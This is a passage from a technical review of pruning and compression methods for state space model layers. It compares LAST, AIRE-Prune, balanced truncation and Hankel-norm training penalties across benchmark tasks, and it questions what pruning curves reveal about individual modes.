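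Gwak and colleagues traced the problem on Path-X to the last two of the six layers. These had lower raw scores than every other layer except the first, so Global pruned too many of their modes once the overall pruning ratio reached 40%. LAST's normalisation protected these two layers, and it pruned many modes from the first layer instead.

ListOps was the hardest task to prune. Its S5 layers started with only 16 modes, or eight conjugate pairs, and removing even 10% caused a large loss. The small starting size can't fully explain this, because the S4D models for ListOps had 8,192 modes per layer and LAST could still remove only 10% of them within the one-point limit.

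Gwak and colleagues tested whether the score itself matters by applying several cruder rules to the S5 models at the same pruning ratios. The magnitude rules score a mode as |λ| times the lengths of its input and output weight vectors. The right-hand column omits ListOps, where no rule deleted anything.

| Rule | Average loss in points | Average loss without ListOps |
|---|---|---|
| Random single parameters | 59.92 | 66.58 |
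| Random modes | 29.53 | 32.82 |
| Magnitude, equal share per layer | 22.03 | 24.48 |
| Magnitude, divided by running sum | 18.07 | 20.07 |
| Magnitude, raw ranking | 17.49 | 19.43 |
| H-infinity, raw ranking (Global) | 7.51 | 8.35 |
| H-infinity, equal share per layer (Uniform) | 4.32 | 4.80 |
| H-infinity, divided by running sum (LAST) | 0.52 | 0.58 |

Zeroing random parameters lowered scores by an average of 66.58 points on the nine tasks other than ListOps. Guessing would lower them by 66.8 points, so the models lost nearly everything they had learned. Gwak and colleagues explain that scattered zeros alter the dynamics of every mode, whereas deleting whole modes leaves the remaining ones unchanged. In the Path-X models, for example, each mode has 128 input weights, and zeroing a random third of them changes the input to nearly every mode.

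Deleting a random third of the modes cut the networks' accuracy above chance by about half, so the modes are not so redundant that just any third can be removed without a large loss.

Comparing the two equal-share rules is the cleanest test of the score, because both remove the same number of modes from each layer and differ only in which modes they remove. Replacing magnitude with the H-infinity norm reduced the loss from 22.03 to 4.32 points. When |λ| rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the magnitude score grows by only 11%, but the peak gain grows a hundredfold. The result is therefore good evidence that these networks rely on slowly decaying modes as a class. This comparison doesn't test whether different slow modes do different things.

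LAST tends to delete fast and high-frequency modes, as shown by a plot of the eigenvalues that survived in the sixth layer of one Path-X model. The scoring largely produces this pattern, so the plot is not independent evidence about what the network uses. But accuracy on Path-X held up at 30% pruning, so the network did not need the deleted modes for that task. Gwak and colleagues suggest that future training methods could keep eigenvalues out of the fast and high-frequency regions from the start.

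They also tested the speech models on recordings at half the original sampling rate, after adjusting the step sizes to match. The full S5 model reached 94.26%, and the version without 20% of its modes reached 94.11%, so the deleted modes were evidently not needed at the lower sampling rate either. However, the task was still to recognise the same 35 words.

LAST removed 80% of S4D's modes on Text, 60% on Retrieval and 30% on colour photographs, but only 10% on ListOps, Pathfinder and Speech Commands. It removed none on Path-X and Image. On average, it removed 25% of the modes, with a loss of 0.32 points.

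The result for Image is zero because the algorithm could not sort the modes by their H-infinity scores. Each S4D layer for this task has 32,768 modes, and their scores were below the precision of the computer's number format. The zero should therefore not count as evidence that the network needed every mode.

### What AIRE-Prune removed

Padhy and colleagues report that AIRE-Prune removed an average of 60.8% of modes from S5 models on the six Long Range Arena tasks, with an average loss of 0.29 points. LAST removed 33% on the same tasks, so AIRE-Prune's energy score appears to allow almost twice as much pruning.

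The table compares the two algorithms. In *Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models*, Schwerdtner, Berman and Peherstorfer (2025) read LAST's accuracies at high pruning ratios off the curves that Gwak and colleagues had published. The last column uses their readings for Text, Image, Pathfinder and Path-X. The readings seem reliable because the one for Text at 60% pruning is 88.48%, close to the published 88.52%.

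| Task | Full model | Removed by AIRE-Prune | Accuracy afterwards | LAST at a similar ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 61.48 | 20% | 61.48 | large loss at 10% |
| Text | 88.88 | 80% | 88.24 | 80.26 at 80% |
| Retrieval | 91.20 | 50% | 90.11 | 90.42 at 50% |
| Image | 87.30 | 65% | 87.30 | 62.93 at 60% |
| Pathfinder | 95.15 | 80% | 95.15 | 49.96 at 80% |
| Path-X | 98.41 | 70% | 98.41 | 49.16 at 70% |
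| Speech Commands | 96.43 | 45% | 96.40 | 96.31 at 20% |

On Retrieval, AIRE-Prune did slightly worse than LAST at the same ratio, and its loss of 1.09 points is just over the one-point limit. It did far better on most of the other tasks.

Four of the pruned accuracies equal those of the full model to two decimal places, which is surprising. The full-model figures are averages over the three seeds that Gwak and colleagues trained, and the standard deviations across seeds on these four tasks were 0.12 to 0.41 points. Padhy and colleagues ran their own S5 models, so even their unpruned accuracies would not normally match these averages exactly. They report neither the number of runs nor any standard deviations. Perhaps their table repeats the full model's accuracy wherever pruning caused no visible loss, but they do not say so.

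AIRE-Prune also worked on S4D. It removed 35% of the modes on ListOps with a loss of 0.35 points, 90% on Text with a loss of 0.57, and 40% on Image with a loss of 0.70. The Image result supports the view that LAST's failure on that task was numerical. The paper gives no S4D results for Pathfinder or Path-X, the two tasks on which the algorithms' results differ most.

In small Mamba models trained on the same benchmark, AIRE-Prune removed 60% of the state channels on Retrieval and 80% on Image, and accuracy fell by less than one point on each. On Text it removed 45% and accuracy fell by 1.79 points, which Padhy and colleagues count as "negligible degradation". The Mamba models were already weak before pruning, scoring 72.14% on Retrieval compared with 91.20% for S5. Padhy and colleagues leave adapting the score to Mamba's input-dependent recurrence for future work, so these results show only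 that the score worked as a heuristic, not that its theory applies to Mamba.

AIRE-Prune deleted modes very unevenly across layers. On Pathfinder and Path-X it pruned the later layers first, and Padhy and colleagues state that it removed entire layers at high pruning ratios. By their formula, though, the strongest mode in a layer has a ratio of almost exactly 1, so no layer should disappear. They also write that a pruning ratio of 100% would leave one conjugate pair per layer, so "removed" may mean reduced to a single pair. In either case, a layer the network does not need provides little information about its individual modes. The skip connection carries the signal past the layer, and the experiment shows only that the network could do without the modes' combined output.

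### The disagreement over Pathfinder

The gap between AIRE-Prune and LAST on Pathfinder is too large to be chance. The two teams used the same network design and training settings, and their pruning scores differ only in how much weight they give to slow decay. Padhy and colleagues report 95.15% accuracy for AIRE-Prune after removing 80% of the modes, which left an average of 51 per layer. LAST removed only 60%, leaving about 102 per layer, but its accuracy was 50.51%, which is no better than guessing. If both results are correct, LAST must have removed one or more modes that AIRE-Prune kept.

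LAST could in principle discard fast modes with large weights that AIRE-Prune would keep, which might explain the gap between the two methods. But the gap is just as wide on Path-X, the task with the longest sequences, where a preference for slow modes should not be an obvious disadvantage.

How pruning is divided among layers could also be responsible. Padhy and colleagues note that LAST prunes layers more evenly than AIRE-Prune does, so perhaps LAST prunes an important layer too much and less important ones too little. But Gwak and colleagues attributed the collapse of their Global rule on Path-X to excessive pruning of the last two layers, the fifth and sixth. AIRE-Prune also pruned the later layers on Path-X, reportedly without any loss.

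*S4oP* (Deano, Ziche and Bombieri, 2026), which prunes whole channels from S4D and its non-diagonal predecessor S4, gives some support to the idea that later layers matter less. Leaving the first layer of an S4 model with a single active channel reduced accuracy on Pathfinder from 94.77% to 51.13%, while doing the same to the sixth layer gave 96.03%. However, the method combines pruning with further training, so these results do not show that a network could lose its later layers without further training.

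Schwerdtner and colleagues trained their own networks of similar design and compressed them with balanced truncation, which is not limited to deleting existing modes. Accuracy on Pathfinder was 60.21% after a 60% reduction and 50.35% after an 80% reduction. These results make AIRE-Prune's 95.15% look more surprising, but they are weak evidence against it because these networks may have been harder to compress. On Text, the same procedure reached only 51.32% after an 80% reduction, far below LAST's 80.26%.

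Gwak and colleagues have published their code, and the AIRE-Prune paper says its code will follow. Schwerdtner and colleagues took their LAST figures from published curves, so their table is not a replication. Running both algorithms on the same trained weights would settle much of the disagreement. For now, the Pathfinder and Path-X results deserve caution. Without these two tasks, AIRE-Prune would still have a clear advantage, with an average pruning ratio of about 54% compared with 35% for LAST.

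### What the shape of a curve can show

Padhy and colleagues base a stronger claim on plots of accuracy against pruning ratio. They observe that AIRE-Prune's accuracy stays nearly flat as modes are removed and then drops sharply, whereas the accuracy of the other methods declines smoothly. They conclude that their ranking separates important from unimportant modes by "a wide margin". They attribute the smooth declines to rankings that mix the two groups.

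The contrast is less clear than this suggests. LAST's accuracy on Pathfinder also stayed flat and then fell steeply, but the fall came earlier. It was 94.45% at 30% pruning and at chance by 60%. On Text, accuracy declined more gradually, from 88.48% at 60% pruning to 85.05% at 70%, 80.26% at 80% and 57.08% at 90%.

More importantly, a flat stretch followed by a drop does not reveal how a network distributes its work. Imagine a layer with ten modes, in which accuracy remains perfect while the seven weakest disappear and falls to chance when the eighth goes. At least four arrangements would produce this curve:

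- **Separate jobs.** Seven modes are unused. Each of the other three does a different job, and the task requires all three jobs.
- **Joint response.** Seven modes are unused. The other three combine into a single response, like the delayed responses described earlier, and none of them does anything useful alone.
- **Equal shares.** All ten modes contribute equally to one signal, and the network answers correctly as long as at least three units of the signal remain.
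- **Spare copies.** The modes form three groups of interchangeable copies, with four, three and three members. The task requires one mode from each group, and the three strongest modes happen to come from different groups.

The modes have separable functions only if each does a separate job. If they all contribute equally, they are equally important, and the sharp drop in accuracy comes from how accuracy is defined, because a classifier's answer stays the same until the signal crosses a decision boundary.

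Other deletions would distinguish some of these cases, as the table shows.

| Arrangement | Effect of deleting only the strongest mode | Chance of full accuracy after deleting three random modes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate jobs | one job lost | 29% |
| Joint response | whole response lost | 29% |
| Equal shares | none | 100% |
| Spare copies | none | 98% |

The random baseline of Gwak and colleagues is close to the experiment in the right-hand column. Deleting a random third of the modes halved the accuracy above chance, so neither equal shares nor spare copies can fully explain how their S5 models work. The networks must contain modes, or combinations of modes, without adequate substitutes. The baseline cannot show whether the modes do separate jobs or produce a joint response, because random deletion would damage both. To tell these apart, researchers would have to delete strong modes individually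 and check which behaviours change.

Neither paper reports such a test. The Pathfinder models have six layers with 256 modes each, 1,536 in total, so each 10% step along the curve deletes about 154 modes at once. Even in the much smaller ListOps models, a 10% step deletes about 13.

The order of deletion also matters. Suppose that, in the arrangement with spare copies, a different score ranks all three members of one group lowest. Accuracy then collapses at the third deletion instead of the eighth, so the same network appears able to lose two modes under one ranking and seven under the other. LAST and AIRE-Prune could in principle produce different curves on Pathfinder for this reason. The position of the drop would then depend on the ranking and would not measure how many modes are unimportant.

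The deletion order also affects which mode appears essential. Accuracy falls when the last copy is deleted, so that copy seems essential and the earlier ones seem useless, although any of them could have served the same function. This is a particular risk with the running-sum ratio, which gives interchangeable modes very different values.

Smooth curves are just as ambiguous. Suppose a network needed each of ten modes to classify a different tenth of the film reviews, and guessed on the reviews whose mode had been deleted. Deleting the modes one by one would lower accuracy in equal steps from 100% to 50%. The modes would have completely separate functions, yet Padhy and colleagues attribute this kind of curve to a poor ranking.

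A smooth decline in mean accuracy can also result from averaging networks that each collapse sharply at slightly different pruning ratios. For Global on Path-X, mean accuracy at 30% pruning was 69.21%, with a standard deviation of 20.57 points over three seeds. Those numbers would fit one network that still scored above 90% and two that had fallen below 60%.

Gwak and colleagues suggest that the Uniform rule fails at high pruning ratios because some layer runs out of dispensable modes before the others do. Since each layer feeds the next, one damaged layer can ruin the output of the whole network. A sharp drop may therefore happen when a single layer becomes too small. This explanation does not require a margin between individual modes.

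### Whether S4D modes have fixed roles

Gwak and colleagues suggest that S4D modes have set roles, based on average pruning ratios of 25% for S4D and 33% for S5. But the S5 average includes the two tasks with digits, on which they did not test S4D. The S4D average includes a zero on Image, where S5 reached 30%, but that zero came from the numerical failure. On the other seven tasks, the gap is smaller, with averages of about 29% for S4D and 31% for S5. Summed over those tasks, the ratios differ by only 20 percentage points, or two steps of the 10% grid.

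AIRE-Prune's results do not show a difference between S4D and S5 either. On ListOps, Text and Image, the three tasks with figures for both designs, it removed an average of 55% of the modes from each, so there is little difference for fixed roles to explain. Even a clear difference could have had other causes, such as S4D layers having many more modes than S5 layers.

Deano and colleagues tested the importance of S4D channels more directly by removing whole channels, each with all its modes, and passing the channel's input straight through. They chose the channels at random but took more from later layers. At each stage they tried several random selections, retrained each for an eighth of the original training time and kept the best. The S4D model for Text scored 87.25% before pruning and 87.90% with 70% of its channels removed. On Pathfinder, accuracy fell from 98.66% to 97.54% with the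 same share removed. On ListOps it fell much more, from 59.70% to 49.35%, though it was still 58.75% with 30% removed.

Deano and colleagues conclude that the number of channels removed from each layer matters more than which ones. This shows that most channels are replaceable if the network can adapt. They may still have had distinct roles before pruning, because retraining could have moved those roles to the surviving channels. The results weaken the argument that belonging to a channel makes a mode's role permanent.

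A mode's importance may also vary with the input. In Mamba models, Bhattacharya found that the state channels carrying most of a layer's output changed from one text to another. In the layers where this effect was strongest, choosing which half of the channels to keep for each stretch of text gave about half the output error of keeping the same half throughout. The effect may be weaker in S4D and S5, which have fixed recurrences, but different inputs still drive their modes to different degrees. LAST and AIRE-Prune don't account for this variation because their scores don't depend on the input.

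## Reduction after a change of coordinates

LAST and AIRE-Prune can only keep or delete the modes that training produced. Balanced truncation, a standard method in control engineering, first mixes those modes into new state coordinates, ordered by how much they contribute to the layer's output, and then drops the weakest. It can exploit redundancy that modal truncation cannot, such as when one strong mode could replace a hundred similar weak ones. However, the reduced layer's modes are new, so its accuracy is weak evidence of what any original mode did.

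### How balanced truncation works

The method starts from two n × n matrices called Gramians. The controllability Gramian P measures how strongly the input drives each direction of the state, where a direction is a weighted combination of modes. The observability Gramian Q measures how strongly each direction affects later outputs:

P = BBᴴ + ΛBBᴴΛᴴ + Λ²BBᴴ(Λᴴ)² + …

Q = CᴴC + ΛᴴCᴴCΛ + (Λᴴ)²CᴴCΛ² + …

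For a general system, engineers find these sums by solving matrix equations. When Λ is diagonal, every entry is a geometric series with a simple closed form:

Pᵢⱼ = BᵢBⱼᴴ / (1 − λᵢλ̄ⱼ)

Qᵢⱼ = CᵢᴴCⱼ / (1 − λ̄ᵢλⱼ)

*Model Compression Method for S4 with Diagonal State Space Layers* (Ezoe and Sato, 2024) explains the Gramians in terms of energy. The least input energy needed to move the state from zero to x is xᴴP⁻¹x. If the state starts at x and no more input arrives, the layer's total output energy is xᴴQx. A direction matters little if only a very large input can reach it, or if it hardly affects the output.

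No mode acts on another in the update rule, but the off-diagonal entries of the Gramians P and Q are usually not zero. Schwerdtner and colleagues point out that a block structure in the state matrix does not carry over to the Gramians, which also reflect how the parts of the layer interact. The cross terms that LAST and AIRE-Prune ignore come from these off-diagonal entries.

Neither Gramian alone reliably measures a mode's importance, because rescaling the mode's input and output weights by reciprocal factors changes both Gramians but not the layer's output. The Hankel singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₙ are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the product PQ of the two Gramians, and this rescaling doesn't change them. For a layer with one mode, the only Hankel singular value is ‖C₁‖‖B₁‖/(1 − |λ₁|²).

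To reduce a layer from n state dimensions to r, balanced truncation takes five steps:

1. Compute P and Q.
2. Find the balancing transformation T. One way is to decompose P^{1/2}QP^{1/2} as US²Uᴴ, where U is unitary and S is diagonal, and set T = S^{1/2}UᴴP^{−1/2}. In the new coordinates Tx, both Gramians equal S, whose diagonal holds the Hankel singular values in decreasing order.
3. Rewrite the layer in these coordinates, with state matrix TΛT⁻¹, input weights TB and output weights CT⁻¹.
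4. Keep the first r coordinates. This leaves the top-left r × r block A_r of the state matrix, the first r rows B_r of the input weights and the first r columns C_r of the output weights.
5. Diagonalise the block as A_r = VMV⁻¹. The diagonal of M contains the new eigenvalues, with input weights V⁻¹B_r and output weights C_rV.

The last step restores the diagonal form that lets these layers run with little compute. The new eigenvalues are generally not a subset of the old ones, because T mixes all the modes and a block's eigenvalues are not usually eigenvalues of the whole matrix.

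If the original layer is stable, so is the reduced one, and its error has a known limit. With G for the original transfer function and Ĝ for the reduced one,

σ_{r+1} ≤ ‖G − Ĝ‖∞ ≤ 2(σ_{r+1} + … + σₙ)

The peak gain of the error is at most twice the sum of the discarded Hankel singular values. The lower limit applies to every system with r state dimensions, however it is built. Engineers can therefore tell from the singular values whether a layer has a good small approximation. In *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025) choose the smallest r for which the r largest singular values make up a set share of the total.

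Hankel singular values do not depend on the coordinates of the state. An invertible change of coordinates T turns P into TPTᴴ and Q into T⁻ᴴQT⁻¹, so their product becomes T(PQ)T⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues as PQ. The values therefore describe the layer's input-output behaviour rather than particular modes. A layer with 256 modes has 256 Hankel singular values (some possibly zero), but in general the values cannot be matched to individual modes.

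### Merging two modes

Suppose a layer with one input and one output has two modes, with eigenvalues 0.90 and 0.89 and all input and output weights equal to 1. The energy of its impulse response is 5.26 + 4.81 + 10.05 = 20.12, where the last number is the cross term. Deleting the second mode produces an error with energy 4.81, or 24% of the total. The remaining response is about half the size of the original at every step, so it has only 26% of the original energy.

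Replacing both modes with a single new one, with an eigenvalue of 0.895 and a weight product of 2, gives an error energy of about 0.00004, or two millionths of the total. Modal truncation also leaves one mode, but it cannot produce this one because neither original mode has the right eigenvalue or weight.

Balanced truncation finds almost exactly this replacement. The Hankel singular values of the pair are 10.07 and 0.0064, so one dimension is enough. The method keeps a coordinate of about 0.72x₁ + 0.69x₂ and drops one of about 0.69x₁ − 0.72x₂. Both modes receive the same input and decay at nearly the same rate, so their difference is small and hardly affects an output that adds them. The new mode has an eigenvalue of 0.8952 and a weight product of 1.999. The peak gain of the error is at most 0.013, compared with the original pair's peak gain of 19.1.

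The method also detects cancellation. If the second output weight is −1 instead, the layer becomes the cancelling pair discussed earlier, in which each mode looks important on its own but the two together do almost nothing. The layer's Hankel singular values are only 0.57 and 0.11, whereas the same two modes treated as separate layers would have values of 5.26 and 4.81.

Successful balanced truncation shows that a few state dimensions are enough to reproduce what the layer does, but not that any of the original modes had its own function. In the merging example, the original layer had two memories, with half-lives of 6.6 and 5.9 steps, while the reduced layer has one, with a half-life of 6.3 steps. Someone who inspected only the reduced layer would describe a memory that was never a mode of the trained network.

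The original modes are still not arbitrary, because a layer has only one set of modes, up to scaling, if its eigenvalues are distinct, the input drives every mode, and every mode affects the output. But very different sets of modes, even sets of different sizes, can produce almost the same output, and the rest of the network receives only that output.

### Retraining a reduced network

Ezoe and Sato applied balanced truncation to trained networks with diagonal state space (DSS) layers. DSS is closely related to S4D, and each channel has its own small system, as in S4D. They reduced each system separately, converted it back to diagonal form and used the result to initialize a second round of training. All other weights started from their values after the first round.

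Their main experiment used the film-review task, Text, and a small network with four layers and 16 channels. The table gives the results for a model that started with 128 modes per channel. The last column gives the results for separate models, trained once at each size from a standard initialisation.

| Modes per channel | After truncation | After retraining | Trained once at this size |
|---|---|---|---|
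| 128 (no truncation) | 82.16% | 83.59% | 82.16% |
| 64 | 50.13% | 83.82% | 81.58% |
| 32 | 50.00% | 83.70% | 80.26% |
| 16 | 50.05% | 84.02% | 81.90% |
| 8 | 50.36% | 84.12% | 80.71% |
| 4 | 50.12% | 83.77% | 79.48% |

With half its dimensions removed, the network performed no better than chance. After retraining, every reduced model did better than the original, including the one with four modes per channel. Ezoe and Sato found the initial drop unsurprising because very few of the 128 Hankel singular values were small. They say the theory of balanced truncation does not predict the recovery.

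Ezoe and Sato emphasise the comparison with models trained once, which had less training. Retraining the full model without truncation raised its accuracy from 82.16% to 83.59%. At eight modes, retraining alone therefore accounts for about 1.4 of the 2.0 points gained over the original. The remaining half a point or so could easily be chance, since the table has only one result per setting.

The collapse was less complete on other tasks. On ListOps, halving 64 modes to 32 lowered accuracy from 51.80% to 36.10%, still well above the 10% expected from guessing. On Retrieval, accuracy fell from 81.89% to 58.07%. Retraining raised both models above their original accuracy.

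Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Compression Method for Deep Diagonal State Space Model*, looked for a better starting point for retraining than balanced truncation, which does not generally give the smallest possible error in any standard norm. They searched for the diagonal system with r modes that minimises the H2 norm of the error, starting from the result of balanced truncation and improving the eigenvalues and output weights by gradient descent. For a given input energy, a small H2 error limits how far the outputs of the original and reduced systems can differ at any moment.

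Balanced truncation also assumes that the input never ends, but real sequences do. Sakamoto and Sato therefore tested versions that count errors only up to a time limit. When they set this limit to the actual sequence length, balanced truncation could produce unstable systems. On ListOps, these systems reached only 17.80% accuracy at every size, even after retraining, while the ordinary version reached about 60%.

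The network for Text had four layers of 128 channels, with 64 modes per channel, which made 512 separate systems. Its accuracy was 84.49%. The table compares ordinary balanced truncation with the H2 method without a time limit.

| Modes per channel | Balanced truncation | H2 method | Balanced truncation, retrained | H2 method, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 62.26% | 64.51% | 83.78% | 84.06% |
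| 16 | 53.10% | 50.58% | 83.93% | 84.08% |
| 8 | 53.54% | 50.30% | 84.36% | 84.03% |
| 4 | 59.94% | 50.14% | 83.80% | 83.66% |
| 2 | 61.20% | 50.28% | 83.46% | 84.06% |

Their best compressed model used the H2 method with the time limit set to the sequence length. With two modes per channel and 1/32 of the original model's state-space parameters, it reached 84.51% after retraining, slightly above the original.

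As a control, Sakamoto and Sato replaced the trained modes with random stable ones before retraining. With two modes per channel, the average accuracy over five runs was 80.60% from the random start, 83.64% from balanced truncation and 84.22% from the time-limited H2 method. In a further test with ten seeds, the H2 method was significantly better than balanced truncation (p = 0.0093). Starting from a reduced system therefore improved accuracy by about three points over a random start, but retraining recovered most of the accuracy even from random modes.

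The task also requires few modes. A model trained directly with two modes per channel reached 83.24%, 1.25 points below the full model. Good accuracy after retraining therefore shows that a small network can solve the task, but not how the large network used its 64 modes.

### Why a better approximation can be less accurate

Before retraining, the H2 method did worse than balanced truncation at 2, 4, 8 and 16 modes, although it started from balanced truncation's reduced systems and lowered their H2 error. Within balanced truncation, too, better approximation did not always mean higher accuracy. Accuracy was 61.20% with two modes per channel and 53.54% with eight, although the error bound is larger for two.

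The choice of norm could be part of the explanation, since lowering the H2 error can raise the peak error. A more basic problem is that Gramians are computed from the layer's weights alone, so they contain no information about which inputs occur or which parts of the output the network uses.

Suppose a layer's output has a large component that is irrelevant to the task and another, a tenth as large, that carries the answer. An approximation that keeps only the large component has a small error but reduces accuracy to chance, while one that keeps only the small component has a large error but may preserve full accuracy. Layer normalisation can create this situation. It subtracts the average over all channels at each step, so if it directly follows the skip connection, a state direction that adds the same amount to every channel has no effect on later layers, even though it may have a large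 Hankel singular value.

Errors also pass from layer to layer. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *A Deep State-Space Model Compression Method using Upper Bound on Output Error*, derived a bound for the whole network. It has the form

output error ≤ constant × (g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + g_Le_L)

where eᵢ is the error in layer i and L is the number of layers. The factor gᵢ multiplies together the largest amplifications that the error could undergo on its way to the end of the network. An error in the first layer passes through the most later layers, so g₁ is the largest factor.

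The bound is far too loose to predict actual errors. Layer normalisation divides by the spread of its input, with a small constant ε to prevent division by zero. In the worst case this multiplies an error by about 1/√ε, which is 316 for the common choice ε = 0.00001. Four such layers could multiply it by ten billion. The researchers call the bound conservative and use it mainly as a reason to keep more state dimensions in the early layers.

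They tested this on Text with a four-layer network related to S5, whose layer outputs contain squares and products of state entries. Their version of balanced truncation approximates both the linear recurrence and these nonlinear terms. The full network had 128 modes per layer and scored 86.66%. The table gives its accuracy after truncation, without retraining. The relative error is the weighted sum of layer errors from the bound, divided by a reference value.

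| Dimensions kept in layers 1 to 4 | Average | Relative error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 16, 16, 16 | 16 | 0.633 | 76.15% |
| 32, 16, 12, 4 | 16 | 0.315 | 82.13% |
| 64, 32, 24, 8 | 32 | 0.022 | 86.27% |
| 96, 48, 36, 12 | 48 | 0.002 | 86.68% |

Moving dimensions to the early layers raised accuracy by six points without changing their total number. This fits with AIRE-Prune, which pruned the later layers first on Pathfinder and Path-X. Large reductions in error generally came with better accuracy, but small reductions did not always. For the second row, further optimisation lowered the relative error from 0.315 to 0.307, but accuracy fell from 82.13% to 81.38%.

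Sakamoto and Sato also compressed an eight-layer language model with 256 modes per layer. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) was 42.12. Keeping 160 dimensions in every layer raised it to 43.83, while keeping the same total but giving more to the early layers raised it to 42.87. With 96 dimensions per layer, or 37.5% of the original, perplexity rose to 111.93. On Text, accuracy had fallen by less than half a point when an average of only 25% was kept. The two networks differ in size and depth, but the contrast suggests that compression can do damage that shows up when a model predicts every next word but not when it gives a single yes-or-no label.

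### Comparing balanced truncation with mode deletion

In the comparison by Schwerdtner and colleagues, balanced truncation does not consistently preserve accuracy better than Gwak and colleagues' LAST at the same size, even though it can merge modes and LAST cannot. Their paper is mainly about a training method that makes layers easier to compress, but they also applied balanced truncation to networks they had trained in the ordinary way. The table compares those results with their readings of LAST's published curves. Neither reduction method involved retraining.

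| Task | LAST, 60% removed | Balanced, 60% | LAST, 70% | Balanced, 70% | LAST, 80% | Balanced, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 62.93 | 71.28 | 36.66 | 41.98 | 17.35 | 21.14 |
| Digits | 95.11 | 91.32 | 89.17 | 13.35 | 62.37 | 11.05 |
| Text | 88.48 | 71.45 | 85.05 | 71.04 | 80.26 | 51.32 |
| Pathfinder | 50.51 | 60.21 | 50.11 | 53.48 | 49.96 | 50.35 |
| Path-X | 50.33 | 56.09 | 49.16 | 50.39 | 49.53 | 50.16 |

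With 70% removed, mode deletion was far better than balanced truncation on Digits and 14 points better on Text, but 5 points worse on Image. On Pathfinder and Path-X, both methods were close to chance accuracy at 70%, although balanced truncation kept somewhat more accuracy at 60%.

The compression method may not be the only cause of these differences, because the two teams trained separate networks. For Image and Text, Gwak and colleagues' networks processed each sequence both forwards and backwards, while Schwerdtner and colleagues' networks processed it only forwards. Schwerdtner and colleagues also built their state matrices from 2 × 2 rotation blocks. Each block is equivalent to a conjugate pair of modes, but training with different parameters can lead to different eigenvalues and weights. To divide the reduction among layers, LAST uses its normalised scores, while Schwerdtner and colleagues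 aimed to keep the same share of the summed Hankel singular values in every layer.

Digits is the fairest comparison in one respect, because both teams' networks read the pixels in only one direction. Its result is also the strangest, since accuracy after balanced truncation fell from 91.32% to 13.35% when the average state shrank from about 51 dimensions to 38, while LAST's accuracy fell by only six points. This is consistent with the theory, because balanced truncation does not guarantee a smaller error than deletion in every case. Alternatively, deletion may have made larger errors, but in parts of the output that the network did not need.

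Results for balanced truncation on Text also vary greatly between studies. Without retraining, Ezoe and Sato's network fell to 50.13% accuracy after losing half its dimensions, and the DSS network of Sakamoto and Sato fell to 62.26%. Schwerdtner and colleagues' network still scored 71.04% after losing 70%, and the quadratic network of Sakamoto and Sato scored 86.27% after losing 75%. The studies used somewhat different versions of the method, but they also used different networks. How much a layer can shrink therefore seems to depend heavily on the network's design and training, not only on how much memory the task requires.

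## Changing compressibility during training

If training affects how far a layer can shrink, changing the training while keeping the task fixed should change how far it can shrink. Of three teams that tried this, two added a penalty to the training loss that favours compressible layers, and one truncated the layers during training. They obtained networks with similar accuracy that needed very different numbers of state dimensions.

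### Penalising modes or directions

Forgione, Mejari and Piga (2024), in *Model order reduction of deep structured state-space models*, trained the same LRU network three times, once normally and once with each of two penalties. Training minimised

prediction error + γR

where γ sets the strength of the penalty R. The two penalties are

R_modal = sum of |λᵢ| over all modes in all layers

R_Hankel = sum of σᵢ over all Hankel singular values in all layers

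The researchers call these the modal ℓ1 penalty and the Hankel nuclear norm. Penalising a sum of absolute values tends to push some of them close to zero and leave others large. The modal penalty therefore favours layers in which few modes have any memory, while the Hankel penalty favours layers in which few state directions matter.

The table compares the penalties for three small layers, each with one input and one output. The pairs come from the previous section and have eigenvalues 0.90 and 0.89.

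| Layer | Modal ℓ1 | Hankel nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| Two modes whose contributions add | 1.79 | 10.07 |
| One mode that replaces them (eigenvalue 0.895, weight product 2) | 0.895 | 10.05 |
| Two modes whose contributions cancel | 1.79 | 0.68 |

Merging two modes into one halves the modal penalty but hardly changes the Hankel penalty, because the layer's output hardly changes. Cancellation almost eliminates the Hankel penalty but does not change the modal penalty, whose formula does not include the input and output weights.

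The penalties also treat long memories differently. Like the magnitude score that Gwak and colleagues tested, the modal penalty hardly changes when |λ| rises from 0.9 to 0.999. With a weight product of 1, the mode's Hankel singular value grows from 5.3 to 500. (The LRU's rescaling of inputs reduces this growth to about tenfold.)

The test data came from vibration tests of an F-16 aircraft. A shaker applied force to the right wing, and the network had to predict the acceleration at three points on the aircraft from that force. The network had six layers with 100 modes each. An LRU stores only one member of each conjugate pair and outputs the real part, so each mode can produce an oscillation by itself. Both penalties used γ = 0.01.

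After training, Forgione and colleagues ranked either the modes by |λ| or the balanced directions by Hankel singular value. They then removed the lowest-ranked ones, either by truncation, which deletes them, or by singular perturbation, which assumes they settle instantly to equilibrium and keeps the effect of their equilibrium value on the output. The table shows how many of the 100 modes or directions they could remove while keeping the average fit within 1% of the full model's. A fit of 100% means perfect prediction.

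| Training | Average fit before reduction | Modes, truncation | Modes, singular perturbation | Directions, truncation | Directions, singular perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 84.2% | 3 | 35 | 28 | 43 |
| Modal ℓ1 | 83.2% | 0 | 91 | 56 | 73 |
| Hankel nuclear norm | 83.4% | 18 | 76 | 89 | 91 |

This is the closest direct test of modes against directions, because the network design, data and training settings were the same for both penalties. With the best reduction method for each, both penalties left nine of the original 100, so the task gives no reason to prefer modes over directions as the natural unit of memory. However, this is only one task, with one training run per penalty, and using the same γ does not make the two penalties equally strong.

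The zero in the modal row reflects how this LRU handles its input. The current input enters the state before the layer computes its output, so a mode with an eigenvalue of zero still contributes CᵢBᵢu(k), even though it remembers nothing. The modal penalty shrinks the eigenvalues but not the weights, so deleting such a mode can still remove a large part of the output. For a diagonal layer, singular perturbation changes only the direct term D, by adding CᵢBᵢ/(1 − λᵢ) for each mode it removes (again taking the real part). The network no longer needed the 91 modes for memory, but it still needed their combined effect on the output.

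In the network with the Hankel penalty, most singular values fell close to zero but none of the eigenvalues did. All 100 modes in each layer kept some memory, although nine directions were enough to preserve the fit. Deleting modes by |λ| alone would have suggested that 82 of them were necessary. Because |λ| is a crude score, pruning with a ranking that also included the weights, like those of LAST and AIRE-Prune, might have removed more.

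### The Hankel penalty on longer tasks

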